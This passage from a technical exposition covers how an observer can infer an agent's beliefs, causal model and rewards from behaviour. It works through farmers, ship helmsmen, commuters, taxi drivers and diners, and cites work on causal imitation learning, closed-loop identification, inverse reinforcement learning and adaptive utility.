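To illustrate the recovery, suppose a farmer scores 1 for covering the hay when the field gets wet or leaving it uncovered when the field stays dry, and 0 otherwise. The observer announces that someone will either push the needle to "low", with probability q, or draw an awning over the whole field to keep it dry. The farmer has to decide whether to cover the hay without seeing the needle or knowing which of these has happened.

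The second farmer believes that pushing the needle to "low" gives a 70% chance of rain. Covering the hay is then worth 0.7q, and leaving it is worth 0.3q + (1 − q). These are equal at q = 5/7, so the farmer covers the hay if q is higher and leaves it if q is lower. An observer who finds this switching point can solve the same equation for the chance of rain the farmer believes in. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through an example with the same numbers.

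If the farmer would leave the hay uncovered after the needle is pushed, the observer replaces the awning with a sprinkler that makes the field wet. The switching points are:

| Farmer's belief | Someone pushes the needle to "low" | Someone pushes it to "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure brings the rain | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| The needle brings the rain | 5/7 | 5/9 |

The first farmer switches at the same point wherever the needle is, so they must think the needle has no effect on the rain. The second farmer's switching point changes with the needle's position.

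As with the bets on the river crossing, the switching points reveal a false belief as clearly as a true one, provided the farmer is trying to get the highest score.

### Which changes the agent has to handle

The full theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable, including those it can't see. Richens and Everitt use "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these interventions and with losing some of its usual information, as when the farmer must decide without seeing the needle.

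If the agent has no regret, the observer can recover the exact causal model of everything that affects its utility, with rare exceptions. For example, an agent that cares only about an outcome's average never needs to know about a variable that affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

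Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't work out which part. Suppose, for example, that the observer changes only how often the pressure is low. If it becomes low on 90% of days, the first farmer expects rain on 64% of days. So does the second, who thinks that the pressure moves the needle and the needle brings the rain. Both farmers make the best possible decisions under every change of this kind, so the observer would have to move the needle by hand to discover that one of them has a false model.

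A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the theorem assumes the agent is told about each intervention, whereas real agents have to notice changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt's paper already contains a good reply. An agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so it must have at least as much causal knowledge as the theorem requires of an agent that is told. The objection still matters to an observer using the method, who has to describe many hypothetical changes to the agent and get it to respond as if they were real.

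Levine points out that the recovery method assumes the observer can ask unlimited questions and learn the agent's exact policy each time. It is still unknown how many ordinary observations would be enough in practice.

The theorem also requires that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This holds for covering hay, which doesn't change the weather, but not for braking, which changes where the car is. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this restriction. One of their examples is an agent that controls a sprinkler and wants the grass to be wet.

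However, the algorithm in the workshop version of their work needs as input which variables the decision directly affects and how they respond, and it recovers only the rest of the causal model. To use it on the driver on ice, an observer would already have to know how the car responds to the brakes, which is what the driver is wrong about.

### When the agent responds to something unrecorded

Observers also face a causal problem, because the agent may respond to things they didn't record. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film motorway traffic from above. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not the tail lights, which drivers use to decide whether to accelerate.

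In a simplified version of the driving example, every variable has two values, and the right action depends on both the recorded traffic and the tail light of the car in front, which is not recorded. The driver always chooses correctly and scores 1. In the footage, the driver appears to accelerate half of the time whatever the traffic is doing, and a program that copies these frequencies perfectly scores only 0.5.

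Someone inferring the driver's beliefs from the footage would also draw the wrong conclusion. The softmax rule implies that if the driver takes an action half of the time, the driver values it the same as the alternative. The driver would appear not to care about the result, or to have no idea what the accelerator does, despite never making a mistake.

Copying works if the imitator can see everything that the expert responds to. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can also work even when the imitator can't, provided that some set of recorded variables accounts for every connection between the expert's action and the result, apart from the action's own effects. They call this condition the π-backdoor criterion. For example, if a driver speeds up slightly when a favourite song comes on, and the song affects the result only through the driver's speed, the imitator doesn't need to know about the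 song. It can speed up at random, as often as the driver does, and do just as well on average.

If no such set exists, the causal structure alone can't guarantee successful imitation, although the particular frequencies in the data sometimes make imitation possible. Zhang and colleagues also show that matching an expert and predicting results are separate problems. In one of their examples, the imitator can match the expert's performance but can't work out how good that performance is. In another, an observer can calculate how well any policy would do, but no policy available to the imitator matches the expert.

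The same reasoning can improve reward inference by showing which recorded variables to include. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combined this reasoning with recent methods of inverse reinforcement learning. On long tasks with hidden causes, its two algorithms did much better than earlier causal methods and sometimes outperformed the expert. Methods that ignored the causal structure learned nothing useful. The researchers designed these tests to include hidden causes, so the results don't show how often such methods fail on ordinary data.

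*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes things that only the expert can see, such as the tail light, from random disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. It uses the history of each recording as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the hidden disturbance. This separates the expert's response to the situation from an accidental association, provided the disturbance doesn't last long enough to affect the history as well.

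### When the observer records too much

Extra variables can also mislead an observer. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan and colleagues identified this as a basic problem in learning from demonstrations. The imitator sees everything the expert sees but doesn't know which parts the expert responds to.

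A driving program that receives its own speed as input may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, because stopped cars in the recordings usually do. A program that receives its previous action as input may learn to repeat it, since drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this repetition the copycat problem. Both programs predict the recorded driver's actions well but fail when the driver would have had a reason to do something different.

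According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a policy for each possible set of causes and then use interventions to find the right one. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra variable, and they tested the method only in fairly simple artificial settings. Later researchers found ways to avoid some of this work. The copycat study deals with one known misleading variable, the previous action, and needs no further access to the environment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting conditions to find misleading variables and hides them from the imitator.

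These remedies have not solved the general problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix or a laborious procedure in which the expert keeps answering new questions. It also notes that researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame covariate shift, in which the imitator's own mistakes lead it into situations missing from the recordings.

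Causal confusion also affects the inference of goals. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study of three robot tasks in which people compared pairs of behaviours and a program inferred the reward function from their preferences. The program credited the wrong features even when it had many comparisons.

An observer of the farmers could make the same kind of mistake. If the sky is always dark when the needle is low, a farmer who covers the hay on those days may be responding to the needle or to the sky. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to reduce causal confusion in imitators, and the observer could watch the farmer's eyes in the same way. But if the farmer looks at both, the observer will have to wait for a day when the needle sticks and no longer matches the sky.

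## How data collection limits what can be recovered

A helmsman keeps a ship on course by turning the rudder whenever the heading drifts. Let x be how many degrees the ship is off course and u how many degrees the helmsman turns the rudder. One time step later, the error is:

x′ = ax + bu

Here a is the share of the error that would remain if nobody touched the rudder, and b is the effect of each degree of rudder. The helmsman always follows the rule u = −0.8x.

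In a simple model of steering, a ship's heading error x becomes x′ = ax + bu at the next time step, where u is the rudder angle. One ship has a = 1.0 and b = 0.5, so its error stays the same until someone steers. Another has a = 0.8 and b = 0.25, so it corrects a fifth of its error by itself but responds only half as strongly to the rudder. If the helmsman always sets u = −0.8x, a 10-degree error leads to a rudder angle of −8 and falls to 6 degrees on either ship. This rule gives x′ = (a − 0.8b)x, which is 0.6x for both ships, so an observer can't tell them apart, however many voyages are recorded. Random gusts don't help, because they change the error but the rudder angle is still −0.8 times the error.

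Control engineers face the closed-loop problem when they study a ship being steered, because the heading determines the rudder angle, which determines the next heading. The same problem affects anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour, because most recorded behaviour comes from agents with settled habits.

### Adding a probing signal

The simplest remedy is for the helmsman to add small, random turns w to the usual rule. The error then follows:

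x′ = (a − 0.8b)x + bw = 0.6x + bw

Data collected while an operator follows a fixed rule may not show how a system responds to each action. Suppose a ship is x degrees off course, the helmsman sets the rudder to u degrees, and the ship is then ax + bu degrees off course. If the helmsman always sets u = −0.8x, the data determine only a − 0.8b. When that value is 0.6, a ship with a = 1 and b = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. The two ships can be distinguished if the helmsman sometimes departs from the rule by a known amount w. For example, if each ship is 10 degrees off course and the helmsman turns the rudder by −7 instead of −8, the first ends up 6.5 degrees off and the second 6.25. The response to w gives b, and then a = 0.6 + 0.8b.

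An input is persistently exciting if it varies in enough different ways to determine all the unknowns. For the ship, this means that the following quantity, in which E stands for an average over time, must be greater than zero:

E(x²) E(u²) − E(xu)²

Under the fixed rule, both terms equal 0.64 E(x²)², so their difference is zero. With random turns unrelated to the heading, the difference is E(x²) E(w²), which is positive however small the turns are.

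Small turns still require a lot of data. If gusts typically push the ship one degree off course per step, the helmsman can estimate b to within about 0.1 from 100 random turns of about one degree. With turns of a tenth of a degree, the helmsman would need 10,000 turns for the same precision.

The two ships can sometimes be told apart without random turns. If the helmsman sometimes used the rule u = −0.4x, the first ship would keep 80% of its error at those steps and the second 70%. A more complicated rule can also be enough, such as one that reacts to the previous reading instead of the current one. Under that rule, after errors of 10 and then 6 degrees, the first ship's next error would be 2 degrees and the second's would be 2.8 degrees.

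*Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) shows exactly when an observer can succeed in the hardest case, where the rule is fixed, linear and noise-free, and nobody adds an outside signal. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* extends this kind of result to systems with several inputs and outputs, and shows that a sufficiently complex rule can make an outside signal unnecessary.

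In *Identification of processes in closed loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström found that one can often get correct estimates from data collected under feedback by fitting the recorded inputs and outputs directly, and that the best experiment may even require feedback. This can fail if the helmsman responds to something the observer didn't record, such as the feel of a coming gust, just as the motorway footage was misleading because it didn't show the tail lights.

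*Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) discusses alternatives to the direct approach. An indirect method estimates how the ship and helmsman behave together, then uses the known steering rule to work out the ship's part, as in the calculation of *a* above. A joint method treats both heading and rudder angle as responses to the outside signal.

### Beliefs that habits never test

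An agent that learns about the world only by following its habits has the same problem as the observer. Suppose a commuter follows the main road to work every day, a trip of 30 minutes. The commuter is sure that the back road takes 40 minutes, but it takes 20. Since the commuter never tries the back road, they never learn that this belief is wrong.

Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller can act both to steer a system and to find out how it works, which he called dual control. A commuter who was less certain might take the back road as an experiment. If the commuter thinks there is a 90% chance that it takes 45 minutes and a 10% chance that it takes 20, a trial takes 12.5 minutes longer than the usual route on average, but has a 10% chance of saving 10 minutes on every later trip. The experiment is worthwhile if the commuter expects to make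 at least 13 more trips afterwards, but never for someone who is sure the road takes 40 minutes.

The commuter is a one-person example of what the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1993) called a self-confirming equilibrium. In a game with such an equilibrium, each player does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the player sees. The players may still be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise.

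An observer learns only that the commuter expects the back road to take more than 30 minutes. The softmax rule gives every action some probability, so in principle the observer could learn more by counting the occasional trips on the back road. But if each minute is worth one unit, a commuter who expects the back road to take 40 minutes will choose it about once in 22,000 trips, or once every 88 years of working days. No realistic record would be long enough to distinguish this commuter from one who expects it to take 50 minutes.

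An agent can also keep false beliefs about actions it takes all the time. Suppose the helmsman is on the first ship but believes it is the second, and wants to minimise the sum over time of x² + 0.36u², where the second term penalises use of the rudder. The best rule for the second ship is u = −0.8x. The helmsman follows it and expects the error to fall by 40% each step. The error does fall by 40%, so nothing the helmsman observes contradicts the false belief. With correct beliefs, the helmsman would steer harder, using u = −1.11x, and the error would fall by 56% each step.

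An observer who knows which ship it is and assumes that the helmsman does too can explain the gentler steering only by a stronger dislike of using the rudder. The weight on u² would have to be 0.94, which is 2.6 times its true value. But an observer who knows the true cost function can recover the false belief. The helmsman's predictions are correct, so the believed values must satisfy a = 0.6 + 0.8b, and among these only b = 0.25 makes −0.8x the best rule.

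### What different changes reveal

If an observer can't infer an agent's beliefs from its habits, the observer can change the agent's situation. What the observer learns depends on what changes and whether the agent knows about the change.

| What changes | What the agent knows | What its response can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, by known amounts | The new rewards | Its beliefs about the dynamics |
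| The dynamics | The new dynamics | Its rewards |
| The dynamics | Nothing about the change | What it expected before the change |

The bonus for a successful river crossing and the different landing sites in Lunar Lander were both changes of the first kind. An approaching deadline also changes the agent's situation, without an experimenter having to intervene.

Changing rewards can reveal beliefs even about actions the agent never takes. An observer could offer the commuter a payment for using the back road, starting with one worth a minute of travel time and raising it by a minute each day. A commuter who thinks the back road takes 40 minutes would refuse until the payment was worth about 10 minutes. (This assumes that the commuter isn't holding out for a better offer.)

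The observer can do this only once, because the commuter's false belief is gone by the time they reach work. Raising the payment in small steps therefore gives a more precise answer than starting in the middle of the range, though it takes longer. Suppose the observer thinks the believed time is between 31 and 45 minutes and starts with a payment worth 8 minutes. If the commuter accepts, the observer learns only that the believed time was less than 38 minutes, and can't ask again. Closing the main road would be worse than either approach, since the commuter would have to use the back road whatever they believed about it.

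### Comparing two environments

Changing the dynamics can reveal an agent's rewards. Suppose a taxi driver works in one city and then in another, wants the same things in both, and knows how quickly cars wear out in each. The driver's noise scale is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The table gives the chance p that the car will be sound next year in three invented cities, with m in brackets, where m is 1 − γp for a sound car and −γp for a worn one.

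| Car this year | Action | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Service | 90% (0.55) | 60% (0.70) | 68% (0.66) |
| Sound | Skip | 50% (0.75) | 20% (0.90) | 20% (0.90) |
| Worn | Service | 60% (−0.30) | 60% (−0.30) | 72% (−0.36) |
| Worn | Skip | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Let D be how much more the driver values having a sound car than a worn one over the long run. The formula of Cao and colleagues, which gives every reward function that fits a policy, then becomes:

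r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + D m(s, a) + constant

In a single city, D could be anything. But the rewards are the same in cities A and B, so the two versions of the formula must agree:

log π_B(a | s) − log π_A(a | s) = D_A m_A(s, a) − D_B m_B(s, a) + k

Each row of the table gives one equation, in which the observer knows the left-hand side and both values of m. The four equations have three unknowns: D_A, D_B and the constant k. The observer can solve for them if the columns for m_A and m_B and a column of ones are linearly independent, which means that none of the three is a linear combination of the other two. The columns for A and B meet this condition, so the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

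City C also differs from city A, but every m in its column is 1.2 times the one for A. Suppose we add 0.66 to the reward for servicing a sound car and 0.90 to the reward for skipping the service, and subtract 0.36 from the reward for servicing a worn car. The driver's behaviour stays the same in both A and C, so an observer who has watched only these two cities can't tell the original rewards from the changed ones. In city B, the change would have the same effect as making a sound car worth 0.18 less per year, so the driver would service the car less often.

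Cao and colleagues' original condition for whether two environments differ enough is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation like the one above. With |S| states, the observer sets up a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and 2|S| columns, one for the value of each state in each environment. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1. For two cities and two states, the required rank is 3.

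The two environments can be quite similar. Rolland and colleagues used two versions of a 100-square grid in which the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it intended. This happened 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. The pair passed the test, and they recovered the true rewards up to a constant.

Observing two agents with the same rewards in the same environment can also be enough if one cares more about the future than the other, provided that different actions have sufficiently different effects. Two taxi drivers in city A would meet this condition because servicing a car affects its chance of being in good condition next year.

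### Rewards that no environment reveals

Some rewards cannot be recovered from behaviour, however many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, a taxi driver who loves rain and one who hates it may behave identically, since neither can change the weather.

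This ambiguity is often harmless. In one test, an agent moved around a grid in a wind it couldn't control. The researchers compared its behaviour under different wind distributions, and using more than four added nothing. The inferred rewards were still wrong, but they correctly predicted what the agent would do under a new distribution. Predictions about the taxi driver would similarly hold until the driver had to decide whether to take a job in a drier city.

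Rolland and colleagues also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for outside reasons. The model has 400 states, so the matrix needs a rank of 799, but its rank was only 552. No number of additional environments could have made the reward recoverable, but the researchers could recover it exactly by making the plausible assumption that it depended only on the firm's sales, existing capital and investment.

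### If the agent doesn't notice

All these results assume that the agent knows the dynamics of each environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could also watch one agent in an environment that changes over time, as long as the agent adapts.

Suppose the taxi driver moves from city A to city B but doesn't realise that cars wear out faster there. The driver behaves as before, so the left-hand side of the equation above is zero in all four rows. Because the columns are independent, the only solution is D_A = D_B = k = 0. The observer would conclude that the driver doesn't care about the car's future condition, and would infer a reward function equal to log π plus a constant. This reward function would fit the driver's behaviour perfectly in both cities, so the observer would see no sign of the mistake.

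If an agent doesn't respond to a change, it may not have noticed, or it may not care. To find out which, the observer could tell the driver how quickly cars wear out in city B and see whether the driver behaves differently.

### When surprise is useful

An agent's ignorance of a change can also help reveal its internal model. In 1994, Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm, which pushed their hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. At first the force bent the path of the hand, but with practice people moved almost straight again. Then, during some movements, the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, and the hand swerved in the direction opposite to the original bend.

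This swerve, called an after-effect, shows that people had learned to expect the force and were pushing against it in advance. An observer couldn't have been sure of this while the robot was pushing, because people could also have kept their hand on course by tensing their muscles. Tensing stiffens the arm, which resists any force without predicting it, but a stiff arm would have kept moving straight when the force disappeared.

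The observer can also estimate how much of the robot's push a person has learned to expect, assuming for simplicity that the hand's displacement is proportional to the unbalanced force. If the hand ends up 2 cm to the right when the robot pushes and 3 cm to the left when it unexpectedly doesn't, the person cancels three fifths of the push. Tensing the arm would reduce both distances by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change this estimate.

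Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also found after-effects in a part of the workspace where people had never felt the force, so people had learned more than a correction for each practised movement. The pattern suggested that they had learned how the force acted on their joints rather than which way it pushed the hand through the room.

The observer sees the hand's path but not the person's muscle commands. When the robot removes the force, the path depends only on those commands, so the after-effect shows what force the person expected. As with the payments to the commuter, measuring the belief also changes it. People who often felt the force disappear would stop expecting it, so the robot has to remove it rarely and unpredictably.

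### Choosing what to test

An observer who can choose the agent's environments needs only a few of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a procedure for an agent that always acts optimally and whose rewards depend only on its state, in a setting where the experimenter can make any action lead to any state with any probability.

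The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament until only the best state remains. The same method finds the worst state. Then, in each of the other states, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best or worst state. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 70%, the current state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. Each experiment can test all the states at once and halve the range in which each reward could lie. With 1,000 states, about 27 experiments are enough to measure every reward to within 1% of the gap between best and worst.

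An experimenter can infer how much an agent values a state by offering to exchange it for a gamble between the best and worst states, with known probabilities. This reverses the many-goals method of Richens and colleagues, which infers probabilities from known goals. It works only if the agent believes the probabilities it is told. Suppose the agent suspects a trick and acts as if the chance of the best state were half what the experimenter says. It would then give up a state halfway in value between the worst and the best only if the experimenter promised the best state with certainty. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the agent valued the two states equally.

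Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a limited set of environments. For instance, an experimenter might be able to move the walls of a maze. An agent that always passes through square y on its way to x may like y, or y may just be on the shortest route. Moving a wall so that the shortest route avoids y would help settle this. Their algorithm always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions.

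A test of this idea used a 10-by-10 maze in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many variants tested got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends active selection to agents that follow the softmax rule. The observer has a fixed set of environments and needs to keep the number of demonstrations low. It first uses each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then calculates how much the agent's behaviour in each environment would change if the rewards were slightly different. An environment is informative if behaviour there would change clearly in response to reward differences that earlier demonstrations revealed little about. The observer requests the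 next demonstration in the most informative environment and updates its estimate.

Villin and colleagues measure success by training a new agent on the inferred rewards and calculating how much worse it does than the expert, under the expert's actual rewards, in the environment where it does worst. They prove that after the first phase this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, although a larger set can make the first phase longer. In an environment outside the set, some loss may remain however many demonstrations the observer collects, because behaviour there may depend on rewards that no environment in the set reveals.

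The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In one test, the ten training environments all differed from each other by about the same amount, while in the other, some pairs were similar and some very different.

| How the observer chose environments | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, with no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
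| Most informative, after the first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The same one every time | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Variety mattered most when the environments were equally different, and selecting them carefully mattered most when some were nearly duplicates. The method did slightly better without its first phase, even though the proof requires that phase. In another test with 100 mazes, this version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

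The method often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. An observer who used only solvable mazes would have missed this easy way to rule out other rewards.

Like Rolland and colleagues, Villin and colleagues assume that the agent knows the dynamics of every environment. To look for false beliefs instead, an observer could keep the environment fixed and choose the known reward for which the candidate beliefs predict the most different behaviour. The observer would also have to consider what each task would teach the agent, because its beliefs may change every time it sees what its actions do. The method of Villin and colleagues can safely repeat an informative environment because the agent's rewards don't change when it acts on them.

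### An airline that was nearly always there

Outside the laboratory, observers usually have to work with whatever variation occurs. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, examine whether American Airlines' route choices could reveal how much competition from Southwest Airlines affects American's profits. Their data cover 2,204 route-quarter combinations between 2016 and 2019, on 241 routes where both airlines appear at some point.

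Southwest was active in 95.4% of these cases, so the data contain little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent. American also has to decide before it knows what Southwest will do, so its choices depend on an average over both possibilities. Suppose a route is worth 2 more to American when Southwest is absent. If Southwest has a 95% chance of serving one route and a 96% chance of serving another, otherwise identical route, American's expected payoffs from the two differ by only 0.02.

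A rank test can't detect when rivals' behaviour varies too little. As Liu and Lin point out, chances of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three different policies. Differences this small make the answer possible to find in principle, but only with a very large amount of data. With a tenth of the variation, an observer needs about 100 times as much data. If profits depend on a particular combination of two rivals, the observer needs about 10,000 times as much, because the effect shows only when both rivals change their behaviour. Liu and Lin prove that no amount of variation in the dynamics can make up for rivals who always behave in nearly the same way.

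The data were divided by period and route length to look for differences in Southwest's behaviour, but in three of the five versions of this analysis, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. In the main version, the matrix had a rank of 42 out of 48, so the data carried some information about most aspects of American's payoffs. But even for the best-measured effect of competition, the range of plausible values was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the range to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

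The problem is probably worse, because routes of different lengths may differ in profitability as well as in how Southwest behaves. The data are even compatible with American ignoring Southwest completely, though they don't show that it does. Liu and Lin also assume that American correctly predicts how often Southwest will fly. If its predictions could be wrong, we could infer even less about its profits from its choices.

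More years of the same data would help only slowly, but a few quarters in which Southwest was absent from many routes could help a great deal. A strike might cause such an absence, but American would know that Southwest was coming back, so its response would not show what it would do if Southwest left for good.

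## Agents that are still learning the dynamics and their own utility

The bonus experiment on the riverbank assumed that the agent's belief stayed the same throughout. Suppose the agent is new to the river. The prize is worth 2 and the agent initially believes it has a 50% chance of success, so it attempts the crossing 73% of the time. By the time the observer adds a success bonus of 1, practice has raised the believed chance to 80%. An attempt is now worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the agent attempts the crossing 92% of the time. An observer who assumes a fixed belief attributes the whole rise in the log-odds of an attempt, from 1 to 2.4, to the bonus, and concludes that the agent believes its chance of success is 140%.

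The observer can at least tell from that answer that something is wrong. If practice had raised the belief only to 60%, the same calculation would give a believed chance of 80% and a prize worth 1.25. Both numbers look reasonable, but the agent never believed its chance was 80% while the observer was watching. Offering the bonus on alternate attempts from the start would help, because learning would then affect attempts with and without the bonus about equally. But few records outside the laboratory come from experiments like this, and most of the methods described so far assume that the agent has finished learning.

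### Learning about supply or about taste

Even an observer who allows for learning may not know what the agent has learned. Suppose a diner who is new in town chooses each evening between a café, where a meal is worth 1, and a stall that sells dumplings. A trip to the stall is worth nothing if it has run out. The diner gets dumplings on both of the first two visits and becomes more likely to go back. There are two possible reasons:

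- **Unsure of supply.** The diner knows that dumplings are worth 2 but not how often the stall has them. After n successful visits, the believed chance is (1 + n)/(2 + n).
- **Unsure of taste.** The diner is certain that the stall has dumplings but has never eaten any, and expects them to be worth 1. Each plate turns out to be worth 2. The diner's estimate is an average in which the original guess counts as much as two plates, or (2 × 1 + n × 2)/(2 + n).

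| Plates so far | Value of a visit if unsure of supply | Value of a visit if unsure of taste | Chance of choosing the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 × 2 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 × 2 = 1.33 | 1 × 1.33 = 1.33 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 62% |

The values match after any number of plates, so as long as the stall never runs out, the observer could watch for years without finding out which explanation is right.

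An observer could distinguish a diner who is unsure of supply from one who is unsure of taste by offering a guaranteed plate of dumplings as an alternative to the café. After two visits, the first diner would accept 73% of the time and the second 62%. The offer works better before the first visit, when the rates are 73% and 50%. Even then, one answer is weak evidence, and the observer can't keep repeating the offer to the same diner, because the diner learns something about dumplings from each plate. It would take about 17 newcomers, all learning in the same way, to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

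Asking people what they expect can be easier than inferring it from their behaviour. In *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, Bonhomme and Denis (2023) use an Italian survey that asked the same households about their expected income in two successive waves. They assume that each household's preferences stay constant, so they can use changes in its stated beliefs to separate the effect of beliefs from lasting differences in taste. They find that expectations affect how much households spend, even at a given current income. The method allows households to learn about their future income, but not to discover that they enjoy spending more than they thought.

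### When the agent doesn't know its own utility

Herbert Simon remarked in 1955 that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot turned this idea into a theory called adaptive utility. The agent has a list of utility functions that might be its own, labelled θ, and gives each a probability. After each choice it notices something, z, such as whether a meal was better than expected, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

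P(θ | z) ∝ P(z | θ) P(θ)

It then values each decision d by averaging over the possibilities:

U(d) = Σ_θ P(θ) u(d | θ)

In a one-off decision, this agent behaves exactly like someone who is certain of the average. The theory matters when more decisions follow. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe trying different goods and brands as an investment that yields information about one's own preferences.

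For example, suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 30% chance that dumplings are worth 2 to them and a 70% chance that they are worth nothing. Eating one plate will tell them which is true, and the café is still worth 1. For a single evening the café is better, because dumplings are worth only 0.6 on average. Over three evenings, starting with dumplings is worth 0.6 + 2 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 3.2, compared with 3 for going to the café every time. A newcomer staying for three evenings should therefore start with the meal they expect to like less. An observer who assumed that people know their own tastes would conclude that this person preferred dumplings.

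Some evidence suggests that shoppers think ahead like this. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane studied American households buying laundry detergent and found that a model in which people try brands partly to learn about them fitted slightly better than one in which people consider only the current purchase. They assumed that people knew how much they cared about clean clothes but were unsure what each detergent did. Someone unsure how much they cared would also have a reason to experiment.

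A person may also avoid experiments. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) introduces the term "trial aversion" for a dislike of choices whose utility is very uncertain. A trial-averse newcomer who always eats at the café would be hard to tell from one who expects to hate dumplings. Organisations can also be uncertain about utility. *Sequential adaptive utility decision making for system failure correction* (Houlding and Coolen, 2007) considers how to fix an unreliable system when nobody yet knows how bad a failure would be.

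Averaging over possible utility functions only makes sense if they share a scale. Suppose we multiply both utilities by ten in the case where the newcomer loves dumplings, so the café is worth 10 and dumplings 20. A dumpling lover who always picks the best meal would still choose dumplings. But for the newcomer, who doesn't yet know their own tastes, dumplings are now worth 6 on average and the café 3.7, so dumplings become the better choice even for a single evening. An observer therefore can't find the right scale by watching people who already know their tastes.

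People can also revise their values just by thinking about them. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits both. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by pausing to refine its values. One condition is that the agent doesn't expect reflection to make an option look better or worse on average. An observer would see the arborist's behaviour change suddenly, even though the arborist had experienced no new outcome that could explain the change.

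### Helping someone find out what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study an observer who can also help. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs. In each round, a person asks for an arm, a robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the payoff. The robot sees only the requests. In the simplest case, the person keeps an average payoff m for each arm and asks for the arm with the highest. After the nth pull of an arm, which pays r, its average changes by:

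m ← m + (r − m)/n

If the person already knew the best arm and only occasionally asked for another by mistake, the robot could pull whichever arm the person had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss would stay finite, however long the game lasted. But this rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning. One unlucky payoff may put the person off the better arm, so they keep asking for the worse one, and the robot takes each request as further evidence that they like it.

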